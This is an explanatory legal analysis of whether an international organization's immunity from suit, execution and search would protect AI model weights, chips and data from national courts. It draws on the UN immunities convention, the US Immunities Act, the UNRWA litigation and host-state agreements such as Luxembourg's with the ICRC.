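# International organization immunity and AI assets: whether models and computers held by an international body escape national courts

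## What immunity protects and which AI assets are at issue

An international organization is a body that states create, usually by treaty, and that has a legal personality separate from its members, so it can sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits itself. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In a 1982 provision of the U.S. Code, Congress defined the term to include any public body that a treaty or other agreement sets up "as an instrument through or by which two or more foreign governments engage" in international affairs. Most international organizations also have immunity, which means that national courts may not hear cases against them and national officials may not seize their property without the organization's consent, called a waiver.

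Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed international bodies that would develop or hold advanced AI models and the computing power behind them. If such a body had the usual immunity, a model transferred to it might no longer be within reach of the lawsuits, subpoenas, creditors and regulators that could reach it while a company held it. The extent of this protection would depend on the kind of asset, who owns it and where it is. The AI assets are model weights, training data, logs and software, and the chips and data centres that run them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers store them as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

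### Why states grant immunity

Immunity is meant mainly to protect an organization's independence from any single member. Wherever an organization keeps its buildings, staff and bank accounts, some state's courts and police have physical power over them. Suppose twelve states share a laboratory and one of them houses its computers. If that state's courts could order the laboratory to stop a project or hand over a file, the state would have a power over the laboratory that the other eleven lack, even if all twelve have equal votes. Immunity is also meant to prevent the courts of different members from issuing contradictory orders.

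The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) also grants immunity for the sake of the organization's work. Its preamble repeats the UN Charter's rule that the organization enjoys such immunities "as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Under sections 14 and 20, state representatives and UN officials do not hold immunity for their personal benefit.

Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, applied this reasoning to AI in an essay on whether CERN could be a model for an AI safety laboratory. It argued that CERN's intergovernmental status, with the immunities attached to it, gives CERN more insulation from political pressure than even national laboratories have. It also credited direct government funding, and it attributed the protection against a domineering member to CERN's council, where each member state has one vote. It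 seems right to look beyond immunity, which keeps a member's courts out of the organization but does not limit the influence of a member that dominates the governing board or pays most of the budget.

### Four separate protections

"Immunity" covers several rules that people often confuse, and an organization can have one without the others. The UN convention and the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 (the Immunities Act) show the differences well. Later treaties reuse much of the convention's wording, and the Immunities Act's central provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*.

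Immunity from suit bars a court from hearing a case against the organization. Section 2 of the UN convention grants absolute immunity, which covers "every form of legal process" unless the UN has expressly waived it in the particular case. The Immunities Act instead gives organizations the same immunity from suit "as is enjoyed by foreign governments", the phrase that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). Foreign governments today have only restrictive immunity in US courts, which has exceptions, chiefly for commercial activity. If an organization sells access to a model, the standard that applies may determine whether an injured customer can sue at all.

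Immunity from execution bars the seizure of an organization's property to satisfy a judgment or secure a claim. It matters most to a claimant who has already won. Under section 2 of the UN convention, waiving immunity from suit does not waive this protection, because no waiver "shall extend to any measure of execution". The UN could therefore agree to be sued over a data centre lease, lose, and still prevent the landlord from seizing its servers. A creditor who overlooks this when negotiating a waiver may win a judgment but be unable to collect on it.

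Inviolability bars officials from entering or searching protected places, and from searching, taking or compelling disclosure of protected papers. It can matter even when nobody is suing the organization, such as when a prosecutor wants its records to investigate someone else. Section 3 of the UN convention makes the UN's premises inviolable and its property immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation by courts, legislatures or administrative agencies. Section 4 protects the UN's archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", so even a document on loan to the UN may qualify.

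The Immunities Act's provision on property and archives is much shorter. Property is immune from confiscation, and from search unless the organization expressly waives that protection. The archives "shall be inviolable". The provision does not mention premises as such or define archives, though a definition was hardly needed in 1945. The drafters of neither text could have considered whether a file of model weights belongs among an organization's archives.

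The fourth protection covers people. UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and under the Immunities Act the acts must also fall within the employee's functions. An engineer who approves the release of a model as part of the job would normally be protected, but not for hitting a cyclist on a weekend drive. In the United States, the organization must also have notified the Secretary of State of the employee, and the Secretary must have accepted the notification. Only UN officials ranked assistant secretary-general or higher receive the wider immunity of diplomats.

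Both texts protect an organization's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". These words matter for AI because organizations often run software on other people's machines. Model weights that belong to an international organization remain its property when they are stored on a commercial cloud company's servers. The servers still belong to the cloud company, and its creditors or regulators do not lose their rights over a machine merely because an immune customer rents it.

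Organizations usually also receive tax and customs privileges, most of which have little bearing on AI assets. One exception may be Section 7 of the UN convention, which exempts articles for the UN's official use from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports". An AI body with the same clause in its founding charter could argue that it may move advanced chips across borders despite a member's export controls. The Immunities Act is narrower and mentions customs duties and import taxes, but not export restrictions.

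### Immunity does not make conduct lawful

All four protections block enforcement, but they don't change what the organization owes or whether it has broken the law. An organization that does not pay for its electricity is still in debt, and one that copies a novel without permission may still have infringed copyright. But the supplier or the novelist cannot get an ordinary court to act.

The UN convention makes little sense unless the UN can have legal obligations while being immune from suit. Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract and other private-law disputes, which presupposes that it can be in the wrong in such disputes. Section 20 requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity where the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not prejudice the UN's interests. Section 21 requires the UN to cooperate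 with national authorities in administering justice and preventing abuse of its immunities. These duties are weaker than a right to sue. The Secretary-General judges when waiver would harm the UN, and an injured person cannot use section 29 to force the UN into court if it offers no settlement procedure.

Because of this distinction, a claim can go ahead under the law that applied all along if the organization waives its immunity. An arbitrator whom both sides have accepted can also award damages for the same conduct, and a company or person who took part in it may still be liable if they have no immunity of their own.

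### Proposals for joint AI bodies

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) sets out the most ambitious plan, a treaty body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, so today's leading models would all fall under the ban. MAGIC would work from a highly secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. The paper deliberately leaves political feasibility aside, and it does not discuss immunity. That omission matters because a single organization would own every advanced model developed from then on, and any immunity it had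 would cover all of them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found several, including MAGIC, that would reserve the riskiest development for one international institution. The others include a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" for models above 10²³ operations and an "international joint AI lab" for models above a level of tolerable risk, which its proposers define qualitatively.

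European plans for a "CERN for AI" are less sweeping and more detailed. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, of which about €25 billion would go to data centres. The institution could license its closed models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing capacity. Ordinary technology companies do both, and restrictive immunity tends not to cover commercial activity. The paper favours a Joint Undertaking under EU law over an intergovernmental organization like CERN, because a new intergovernmental organization would take too long to set up.

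Chatham House had in mind a research body that would need its own data centres and privileged access to companies' models and training data. It doubted that such a body would itself control the most capable systems. It also reported that researchers worry they may need to be able to copy a model to evaluate it properly. If so, a body that set out only to test models could end up holding their weights.

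As of December 2026, no international organization has announced that it holds frontier models which a developer transferred to it under such immunity. Several recent projects come near this in one respect or another:

- Seven EU states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, the non-profit laboratory starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years, and participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. It will take an EU legal form for joint digital projects, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.
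- In February 2026 the Commission opened a contest to fund one project that will train a frontier model, as the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets out. This is money for training a new model, and no existing one changes hands.
- CERN, which does have the immunities of an intergovernmental organization, signed a statement of intent with the French developer Mistral on 15 October 2026. The two plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated particle collisions. If CERN comes to hold the weights, an immune organization will own a substantial AI model, although a specialist one.

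China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization shows that interest in international AI bodies extends beyond Europe. No court has ruled on a frontier model transferred to such a body, so the law has to come from cases about other kinds of organization and property.

### The example body and its six claims

A hypothetical international organization can illustrate how that law applies. It has 12 member states, including the United States, and its headquarters are in Geneva. It owns 60,000 AI chips in Virginia and rents another 20,000 from a private cloud company. It sells access to its models and also holds model weights and training logs received from a US developer.

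An agreement with Switzerland can protect the example body's headquarters, but it does not bind a court in Virginia, where the chips are. The weights are harder to place because the example body may keep copies on both its own chips and the rented ones, and the developer may have kept a copy too. The developer's copy would not have immunity merely because the example body holds another.

Six parties have claims that affect the example body or its assets:

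1. An author began a copyright suit against the developer before the transfer. The model in dispute now belongs to an organization that was not a party when the case started.
2. The family of a US user brings a wrongful-death suit over the model. Here the main obstacle is immunity from suit, and it may matter that the example body was selling access.
3. An electricity supplier is owed $40 million. It has to get past immunity from suit to win a judgment and past immunity from execution to collect.
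4. A federal grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, issues a subpoena for the training logs. The example body need not be a suspect. The question is whether the logs are inviolable.
5. A lender has a lien on 10,000 chips, that is, a right to take them if a loan goes unpaid. The lender wants the chips themselves, so winning a money judgment would not be enough.
6. A regulator orders an inspection of the model. No lawsuit is involved, and the regulator must show both that its rules apply to the example body and that its inspectors may examine the model without consent.

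None of the claims on this list is specifically about staff immunity, but it could come up in at least two of them, since the family may sue individual engineers and the grand jury may want to question them.

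## How an organization obtains immunity in the United States

The example body's 60,000 chips are in Virginia, so US law decides whether the electricity supplier or the lender can reach them. That law gives an organization nothing merely for being international. The Constitution grants no immunity to foreign states or organizations, as the Justice Department argued for the United States (2026) in a court filing in April, and whatever immunity they have comes from Congress and the president, through statutes and treaties. A lawyer can work out whether a particular body has it by asking four questions in order:

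1. Is it a public international organization?
2. Does the United States participate in it under a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorizes or funds the participation?
3. Has the president designated it?
4. Does a treaty or a separate statute give it more than the Immunities Act does, and can a US court apply that text directly?

An organization can benefit from the Immunities Act only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The treaty question doesn't depend on those answers. An organization that no president has designated may still be immune under a treaty, as a New York court held in 2025 in a case about a UN agency.

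### What the Immunities Act requires

Section 288 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *"International organization" defined; authority of President*, sets the conditions for designation. The United States must participate in the organization under a treaty or an Act of Congress that authorizes participation or appropriates money for it. The president must then designate the organization by executive order, and may later withhold or withdraw the benefits.

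The participation condition gives Congress a role in the decision. A president can negotiate and sign a charter alone, but the organization cannot qualify for immunity under the Act unless the Senate has consented to a treaty or Congress has approved US participation by statute. The approval need not mention immunity, and under the wording of section 288 an appropriation for the US contribution would be enough.

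Most presidents have named the law they relied on. *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026), an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives several examples. In 1983 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered whether INTERPOL, the police cooperation organization, met the condition. It found two statutes that named INTERPOL, one that let the Attorney General accept membership and one that authorized the payment of dues. President Reagan's order cited the membership statute. The 1997 order for the World Trade Organization cited the Act that approved the trade agreements behind it. The 2007 order for ITER, the international fusion energy project, cited two statutes that authorized US participation and contributions. ITER is probably the best model for an AI body, since it is also an expensive technical facility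 that several governments share.

The exception is a 2015 order for the International Renewable Energy Agency, which cited no statute beyond the Immunities Act. This isn't necessarily a defect, because Section 288 requires Congress to have authorized US participation but doesn't require the president's order to cite the authorization. Without a citation, however, a judge or a creditor's lawyer has to look for the authorization.

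Congress can also waive the conditions for a particular body. It has authorized presidents to extend the Act's benefits to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which does not meet the definition of a public international organization, and to the African Union, of which the United States is not a member. These authorizations suggest that Congress has regarded the conditions as real limits on the president, since it would have had little reason to legislate if a president could already have designated both bodies.

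### The Board of Peace order

Executive Order 14375 is the most recent test of those limits. In it, President Trump designated the Board of Peace, a new organization that his administration had promoted for peace-building in Gaza and possibly elsewhere. The order, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (White House, January 16, 2026), records his finding that the Board meets the Immunities Act's definition, including the condition of US participation. It refers generally to the Constitution and US law, but the only statute it cites is the Immunities Act.

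Just Security argued that the participation condition was probably unmet. Trump signed the Board's charter and "formally ratified" it on the same day, January 22, without sending it to the Senate, so it was not a treaty in the required sense. None of the appropriations laws enacted since the start of the administration mentioned the Board, and no other legislation appeared to either. The only remaining possibility was that one or more general statutes implicitly authorized US participation, which nobody could assess without knowing which statutes the administration had in mind.

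The order may also have come too early. IRIS (2026), a French institute for international affairs, pointed out that Trump signed it six days before the charter entered into force, so there was arguably no organization yet in which the United States could participate. A new order would easily fix the timing, but the authorization would still be missing.

The government could reply by pointing to the order for the renewable energy agency, but that order shows only that a president may leave out the citation, not that a president may act without the law. It could also rely on the president's finding, since US courts often defer to presidents in foreign affairs. This argument seems better, though still not good. Section 288 makes the approval of Congress or the Senate a condition of the president's power, and the condition would mean little if the president could satisfy it by declaring it satisfied.

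The administration does not seem to have published a fuller answer. In the spring, Just Security's *Some Questions for Congress About Trump's Request for Funding* (2026) was still urging Congress to ask for the legal basis. By then, Trump had pledged $10 billion to the Board, and the State Department's April 3 budget request sought money that could go to "potential contributions" to it. If the designation is invalid, creditors who win in US courts could seize the Board's funds in the United States, including money from American taxpayers.

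If Congress approved the budget request and appropriated money specifically for US participation in the Board, the condition would arguably be met from then on. The administration was also reportedly trying to redirect $1.25 billion that Congress had appropriated for other purposes, which would be much weaker evidence of Congress's consent.

Senator Kelly's *PEACE Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would have Congress find that a designation is "legally effective only if" the United States participates under a treaty or congressional authority. The bill would also deny the Board and its staff any immunity in the United States, whatever the Immunities Act provides. No court appears to have ruled on the order. Until one does, anyone who deals with the Board has to allow for the chance that its immunity fails, and the same would be true of an AI body that a president designated in this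 way.

### When a treaty's immunity clause binds a US court

An organization that wants absolute immunity must look beyond the Immunities Act, which since *Jam* has given only restrictive immunity. The obvious place for it is the organization's charter, which is a treaty. Ratifying a treaty binds the United States towards other countries, but US courts apply it as domestic law only if it is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect in court without a further Act of Congress. If the charter is not self-executing and Congress never passes an implementing law, US courts can properly hear a case against the organization even though the United States may then be in breach of its obligations to the other members.

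Cuban physicians brought a class action against the Pan American Health Organization, a body affiliated with the World Health Organization (WHO), alleging that it had provided their forced labor in Brazil or knowingly profited from it. In *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*, Judge Boasberg (2020) held that the immunity articles of the UN Charter and the WHO Constitution are not self-executing. No court had decided either question before. He also refused to dismiss the claims on grounds of international comity, the courtesy that courts sometimes show to foreign states. That left the organization with only its immunity under the Immunities Act, under which President Eisenhower had designated it in 1960. A claim that it had moved money between governments for a fee could therefore proceed because it concerned commercial activity. The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed the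 decision in 2022.

The United States joined the UN immunities convention in 1970, and in *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the convention is self-executing and gives the UN absolute immunity. The wording helps explain why the convention has been treated so differently from Article 105 of the UN Charter. Article 105 would require a judge to decide in each case which immunities the UN's purposes made necessary, while Section 2 of the convention is a flat rule that a judge can apply as it stands.

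The drafters of an AI charter could mostly address this through careful preparation. They would need a clause as definite as section 2 and a ratification record showing that the president and the Senate expected courts to apply the clause. The United States argued in its April filing that such domestic records matter especially when a court decides whether a treaty is self-executing.

Placing the AI body within the UN system would not guarantee it immunity in US courts. The convention protects the UN and its organs. Specialized agencies, such as the WHO, have a separate convention that the United States has never ratified, so their immunity in US courts depends on presidential designation. Presidents have designated UN-related bodies one at a time, including UNESCO in 1947 and the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1988.

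### The UNRWA litigation

Three lawsuits against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, center on the distinction between an organ and an affiliated agency. In the first, *Estate of Siman Tov v. UNRWA*, victims of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and their relatives sued in New York. They allege that UNRWA knowingly aided the attackers, including by letting Hamas use its buildings. No president has designated UNRWA by name, so its strongest claim to immunity was under the UN convention, which covers it if it is a "subsidiary organ" of the UN.

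In July 2024 the Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was absolutely immune. In April 2025 the Justice Department wrote that UNRWA was not immune. JNS's *Trump administration strips UNRWA of legal immunity in court filing* quotes the department as writing that it had "since re-evaluated that position". According to Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the department now thought that UNRWA worked more like a specialized agency, in part because the UN did not control its daily activities.

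Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case on September 30, 2025. She found that the convention unambiguously covered UNRWA, relying on General Assembly resolutions that call it a subsidiary organ and on a UN organization chart from March 2025. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*, she gave little weight to either administration's statement. According to the post, the case was not difficult and the Second Circuit was likely to affirm.

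The plaintiffs appealed (No. 25-2837), and on January 29, 2026 the government filed a brief urging the court to reverse. Three former attorneys general and other former officials supported the appeal the same day. Their lawyers, Greene, Torchinsky and Foley (2026), argue in *Motion of Former National Security and Foreign Policy Officials* that the separation of powers requires courts to defer to the current executive even though it has changed its position. The appeal was still pending in April 2026 and apparently had not been decided by early December.

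The same dispute has reached two other courts. Victims sued UNRWA and its American fundraising charity in Washington on July 31, 2025, according to *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc*, a case page by the charity's lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights. In a third suit, in Delaware, Schoen (2026) opposed dismissal in January in *Plaintiffs' Answering Brief in Opposition to Defendant UNRWA's Motion to Dismiss*. Neither court has to follow the Second Circuit, so UNRWA could be immune in New York but not in Washington.

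The government set out its argument most fully in the Washington case. It said the General Assembly can discuss, recommend, study and approve budgets, and cannot delegate powers it does not have. UNRWA has about 30,000 employees and a budget of around $1 billion a year, and it runs schools and clinics, so the government argued that it cannot be performing the Assembly's functions and therefore cannot be its organ. The government added that more than 90% of UNRWA's core funding comes from outside the UN. But the Assembly created UNRWA and has since called it a subsidiary organ, which persuaded Judge Torres. The government replied that the Assembly has used the term inconsistently and that the founding resolution of 1949 never used it.

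Heideman, Nudelman and colleagues (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers in Washington, raise a more radical objection in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant UNRWA's Motion to Dismiss*. They point out that the convention's passage mentioning subsidiary organs protects the representatives whom member states send to those organs, not the organs themselves. They are right about that passage, but it may not help them much, because even the government accepts that "United Nations" in the convention includes the UN's organs, and disputes only that UNRWA is one.

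The government insists that its reasoning need not affect any other UN body, because UNRWA is unique. But the same argument could be used against an AI institute that the General Assembly set up by resolution, if the institute ran data centers, sold access to models and relied mainly on voluntary contributions. Such an institute would look much more like UNRWA than like a committee that writes reports.

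The Supreme Court has held that the executive's reading of a treaty deserves "great weight", and the government maintains that this applies to its current view, whatever it thought before. Judge Torres was not persuaded, but that is one district judge's decision. The government also notes that it had not opposed immunity in the earlier cases in which courts found UN subsidiary organs immune. The ruling is therefore decent evidence that a clear text can secure immunity even when the administration opposes it, and the appeal will be a much better test. The case already shows that the government's view can reverse within nine months, in the middle of a lawsuit. An AI body whose immunity depended on a supportive letter from the State Department would risk losing that support at every presidential election.

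Two undecided questions about designation could matter to an AI body. The first is whether an organization must still have US participation to keep its immunity. The Justice Department suggested in a footnote to its 2025 letter that UNRWA was not eligible for designation because Trump had cut off its US funding, but Judge Torres did not need to rule on this. Heideman and colleagues go further and argue that an organization must meet every condition on the day someone sues it. If they are right, an AI body could lose its protection under the Act when the United States stopped participating, even without an order withdrawing it. The second question is whether designating an organization also covers its subsidiaries. President Truman designated the "United Nations" in 1946, and the government contends that this does not cover UNRWA. An AI body that kept its chips in a separate operating entity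 would be wise to have the president designate that entity by name.

### The routes open to the example body

The example body should qualify as a public international organization because its members are 12 states. US membership alone does not settle whether it meets the participation requirement. If the president joined by signature, as with the Board of Peace, a designation would be open to the same challenge. It would be safer to follow the ITER approach, in which Congress passes an ordinary law authorizing participation and contributions, and the president cites that law in the designation order. This route needs only a majority in each house, apart from the Senate's procedural hurdles, and gives the body restrictive immunity.

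To obtain absolute immunity for the organization, its members would need either a self-executing clause in a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approves, or a statute that gives the charter's immunity clause the force of US law. Either way, the Senate or Congress would have to knowingly put an AI developer beyond the reach of American courts. That would be hard to obtain when one of the claims is a wrongful-death suit by an American family. After the Pan American Health Organization case, an appeal to comity probably would not provide absolute immunity without such a treaty or statute.

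Chips or weights that arrive in Virginia before the designation takes effect have no protection under the Immunities Act until it does, and the lender could go to court in the meantime. The members would do better to get the statute and the order before they transfer the assets.

A hybrid organization with both states and private AI companies as members would have more difficulty obtaining immunity. Section 288 does not define "public", and there seems to be no US ruling on a body with mixed membership. The Global Fund is the nearest precedent, and it needed its own legislation. Heideman and colleagues would also require a board of member states or something comparable, although that is an advocate's reading of the statute. Just Security raised a related doubt about the Board of Peace, whose charter names Trump personally as chairman indefinitely, even after he leaves office. The usual reasons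 for exempting an organization of states from US law may not hold when a private individual controls it. They would be no stronger for an organization that gave an AI company a vote on its governing board, where the company could help make decisions about its own former models.

The companies could instead take part as contractors, suppliers or advisers, and leave membership and votes to the states. The body would then have a much better claim to be public. If the companies insisted on full membership, the founders should assume that the president cannot designate the hybrid under the present Act. They should ask Congress to extend the Act to it specifically before anyone transfers a model to it.

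## What a host-state agreement grants and what the host keeps

Designation would settle the example body's position in the United States. In Geneva, where the body has its headquarters, its position would depend mostly on a host-state agreement, a treaty between an organization and a country where it has premises. A charter usually grants immunity in general terms, and the host-state agreement specifies which buildings the immunity covers, who may enter them and who pays for the electricity.

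CERN has had a host-state agreement with Switzerland since 1955, and it has another with France because its site crosses the border. The Netherlands and the United Nations have one for a UN centre on AI and robotics in The Hague (Overheid.nl, 2017). Much of the content of these agreements would also apply to a body that holds frontier models, though they were not written for one.

### A typical agreement, clause by clause

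The European Forest Institute is a research organization based on a 2003 convention between states. Its agreement with the UK, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Host Country Agreement* (2024), is short and fairly typical. The two sides signed it in March 2024, and it was not yet in force when the UK published it that month.

The agreement gives the institute legal personality in the UK. An AI organization would need this to lease a building or order chips in its own name. Otherwise a member state or a company would have to own the hardware, and the organization's immunity for its own property might not cover it.

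The institute's premises are the buildings it uses for official purposes "as agreed with the UK". An organization that added a second server hall would therefore need the host's agreement before the hall became inviolable. Officials may enter only with the permission of the head of office, although they may presume permission in a fire or similar emergency. The institute must not let its premises become a refuge for people avoiding arrest or legal papers. That clause covers only people, so it would not stop an organization from storing a file that a court wanted.

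The immunity from suit and execution is narrower than the UN's. It covers only official activities and has exceptions for vehicle accidents, for counterclaims when the institute has sued, and for arbitration awards where the institute expressly agreed to arbitrate. If the example body's electricity supplier had an arbitration clause in its contract, the last exception would let it enforce any award it won against the organization's property. CERN's 2004 protocol on privileges and immunities has a similar exception to immunity from legal process and also requires CERN to put arbitration clauses in most of its written contracts.

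The institute's archives are inviolable, and their definition includes "computer programmes" and disks or tapes containing data "belonging to, or held by" the institute. This wording comes much closer to covering model weights than anything in the 1946 UN convention, though the legal meaning of archives needs separate treatment. The agreement lists archives among the property that a creditor with an arbitration award may be able to seize, but elsewhere it makes them inviolable "at any time". A court might let the creditor take a server once the organization had removed the data, but the agreement doesn't settle whether it could.

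Nobody may censor or intercept the institute's official communications, including those with third parties, and the institute may encrypt them. For a data centre, this protection could cover far more than letters and email. If selling access to a model were an official activity, customers' prompts and the model's answers would arguably be official communications. Investigators could still ask customers for copies.

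The UK promises little about power supply, on which a data centre depends heavily. It must use "reasonable endeavours" to help the institute obtain services, at the institute's expense, and must provide "information and support" if those services fail. That may be enough for an office, but the example body's 60,000 chips might draw about 90 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. The UN's 1947 Headquarters Agreement with the United States would be a better model, because it requires American authorities to treat the UN's needs during an interruption as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies.

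Employees are immune for their official acts, even after they leave. Staff are defined as people the institute employs, so a contractor's technician who replaces failed servers would not be covered. If an employee is accused of a serious offence and the institute does not waive immunity within a reasonable time, the UK can require the institute to recall or dismiss that person.

The head of office has "the right and the duty" to waive immunity when it would prevent the carrying out of justice, but the head also decides whether it would. The institute must cooperate with the authorities to prevent abuse of its privileges. It must respect UK law, but this duty does not override its immunities, so a regulator might not be able to enforce the law against it. ITER's founding agreement is stricter because it requires the organization to obey French safety law.

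Three arbitrators settle disputes between the UK and the institute about the agreement, but an injured customer cannot use that procedure. When the institute keeps its immunity, it need only "do its best" to settle the customer's claim satisfactorily. The institute must also protect the UK against third-party claims over the institute's activities. A government that hosted an AI developer would probably insist on the same protection, since a model could do far more damage than a forestry office.

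Article 13 should worry an AI organization most. It says that nothing in the agreement affects the UK's right to take measures "it considers useful to safeguard national security or maintain law and order". Read literally, this would let police enter whenever the government thought it useful, and inviolability would give very little protection. Arbitrators would probably interpret it more narrowly, because Article 2 makes the institute's ability to do its work the guide to interpretation. But a government could invoke national security much more plausibly against a frontier model than against a forestry database. An AI body might also try to use the institute's exemption from "economic restrictions on imports and exports" to avoid export controls on chips, but Article 13 could override that exemption.

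### The Luxembourg–Red Cross agreement

Luxembourg and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) signed an agreement in June 2022 that deals with servers directly. The ICRC wanted both an office and leased space in a data centre for its new Delegation for Cyberspace. The agreement entered into force in September 2023. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), the bill that put it to Luxembourg's parliament. Raab-Gray and Marelli's *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025) explains the agreement article by article. Both work for the ICRC and tend to favour broad interpretations where the wording is open.

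The agreement protects the part of a data centre that the ICRC uses, whether Luxembourg provides the space or the ICRC rents it from a company. Officials need the ICRC's approval to enter, with the usual exception for fires and other emergencies. Servers, routers, cabling and virtual machines count as ICRC assets if they are needed to run the data centre, and they are immune from every form of legal process. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, rented equipment also qualifies, because the relevant article of the agreement does not require the ICRC to own it.

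That goes beyond the general rule that a cloud company's creditors keep their rights over machines rented to an immune customer. If its host-state agreement used the same wording, the example body could argue that those creditors may not seize its 20,000 rented chips while it uses them. The argument would work only in the state that had agreed to the wording. A cloud company, or a bank lending to one, would want to know about such a clause before signing.

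The agreement also makes the ICRC's archives inviolable and defines them to include all data, information systems and equipment that the ICRC owns, uses or holds. A server can therefore be both an asset and part of the archives. Luxembourg may not use the contents of the ICRC's documents or data in court, or let anyone else do so, without the ICRC's written consent.

Luxembourg must not interfere with the premises, property or archives "by cyber means". The agreement does not define the phrase, but Raab-Gray and Marelli take it to include remote access, surveillance, and altering or disrupting data. The agreement also protects data in transit against interception. These additions would help protect model weights, which an intelligence service could copy without entering the building or taking anything away. Under an older text that covered only searches and seizures, a host might argue that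 copying was neither.

Another article covers requests for data from abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that let one country directly order a service provider in another to hand over a customer's data. The United States has such agreements with the UK and Australia. An order may forbid the provider to tell the customer, so an organization might never learn that it had grounds to object. Luxembourg promised that any such agreement it makes will clearly exclude ICRC data. The promise is useful, but it doesn't bind a US court that orders an American company to produce data stored in Luxembourg.

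The agreement also gives immunity to people who work for the ICRC through another company, and they cannot be compelled to testify about that work. It lets the ICRC apply its own data-protection rules in place of the EU's. The ICRC decides "in its sole opinion" when to waive immunity, a weaker commitment than the forest institute's duty to waive.

Luxembourg also has duties of protection. If it provides the data centre, it must guard the centre as well as it guards its own. It must also warn the ICRC of cyber threats it knows about, but the agreement does not expressly require it to stop an attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli attribute this partly to the ICRC's need for independence, which too much reliance on Luxembourg's security services could compromise. The problem would be worse for an AI body, because the host's security services might be its best defence against the theft of model weights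 but would also be well placed to steal them.

Whether a data centre can count as an organization's "premises" is unsettled when the agreement does not mention data centres. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that servers reserved for one organization might qualify, but that a shared cloud service holding many customers' data would not. They acknowledge that nobody has explicitly endorsed the idea. They consider the organization's data inviolable as archives in both cases. The example body would still benefit from renting identifiable machines in a separate area, because police could then tell where the protected space began.

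A host might not offer an AI organization the same terms. The ICRC began in 1863 as a private Swiss association, and Luxembourg agreed to treat it as an intergovernmental organization because of the work states have given it in wartime. That work depends on keeping prisoners' and victims' information confidential. A body that sells access to models has a weaker case for such broad protection. Still, the agreement is evidence that a host can give this status to a body with no states on its governing board, which may interest the founders of a hybrid organization with company members.

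### Data embassies

Several definitions in the ICRC agreement come from the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which Estonia signed in June 2017. That earlier agreement provides for a "data embassy", an arrangement in which a state keeps its servers abroad under agreed immunity. Estonia wanted a place for essential data in case it lost the servers at home. The premises are inviolable, Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and everything Estonia stores there counts as its archives.

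Luxembourg provides the space for Estonia's data centre under a lease, and the agreement is subject to international and EU law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's own laws. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, therefore overstated what Estonia obtained when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". According to the agreement's preamble, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies, is not a sufficient legal basis for hosting data. Luxembourg took the same view of a later data centre for Monaco. According to the bill for the Monaco agreement, published by the Chambre des Députés, the centre is not an embassy in either legal or diplomatic terms, although it has similar privileges.

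An AI organization could borrow the clause that treats all stored data as archives, which would remove much of the doubt about whether model weights qualify in that host state. But the same agreement forbids any use of the premises incompatible with its purpose of hosting Estonia's data and systems. If an organization obtained such terms for a backup copy and then used the machines to serve paying customers, the host would have a good argument that the organization had broken the agreement.

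### Why other states are not bound

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a Swiss promise that the example body's weights were inviolable would not by itself stop a Virginia court from ordering the seizure of a copy held there.

For most of its history, INTERPOL worked all over the world but relied mainly on immunities from its host states, Austria until 1946 and France afterwards (Katzenberg and Kuthiala 2026, in *Innovations in Multilateralism*). Elsewhere, its officials often depended on improvised assurances or goodwill. People in several countries sued over its Red Notices, which ask police to locate and provisionally arrest someone. Some other countries also granted it immunity, as the United States did by designation in 1983, but each grant applied only in the country that made it.

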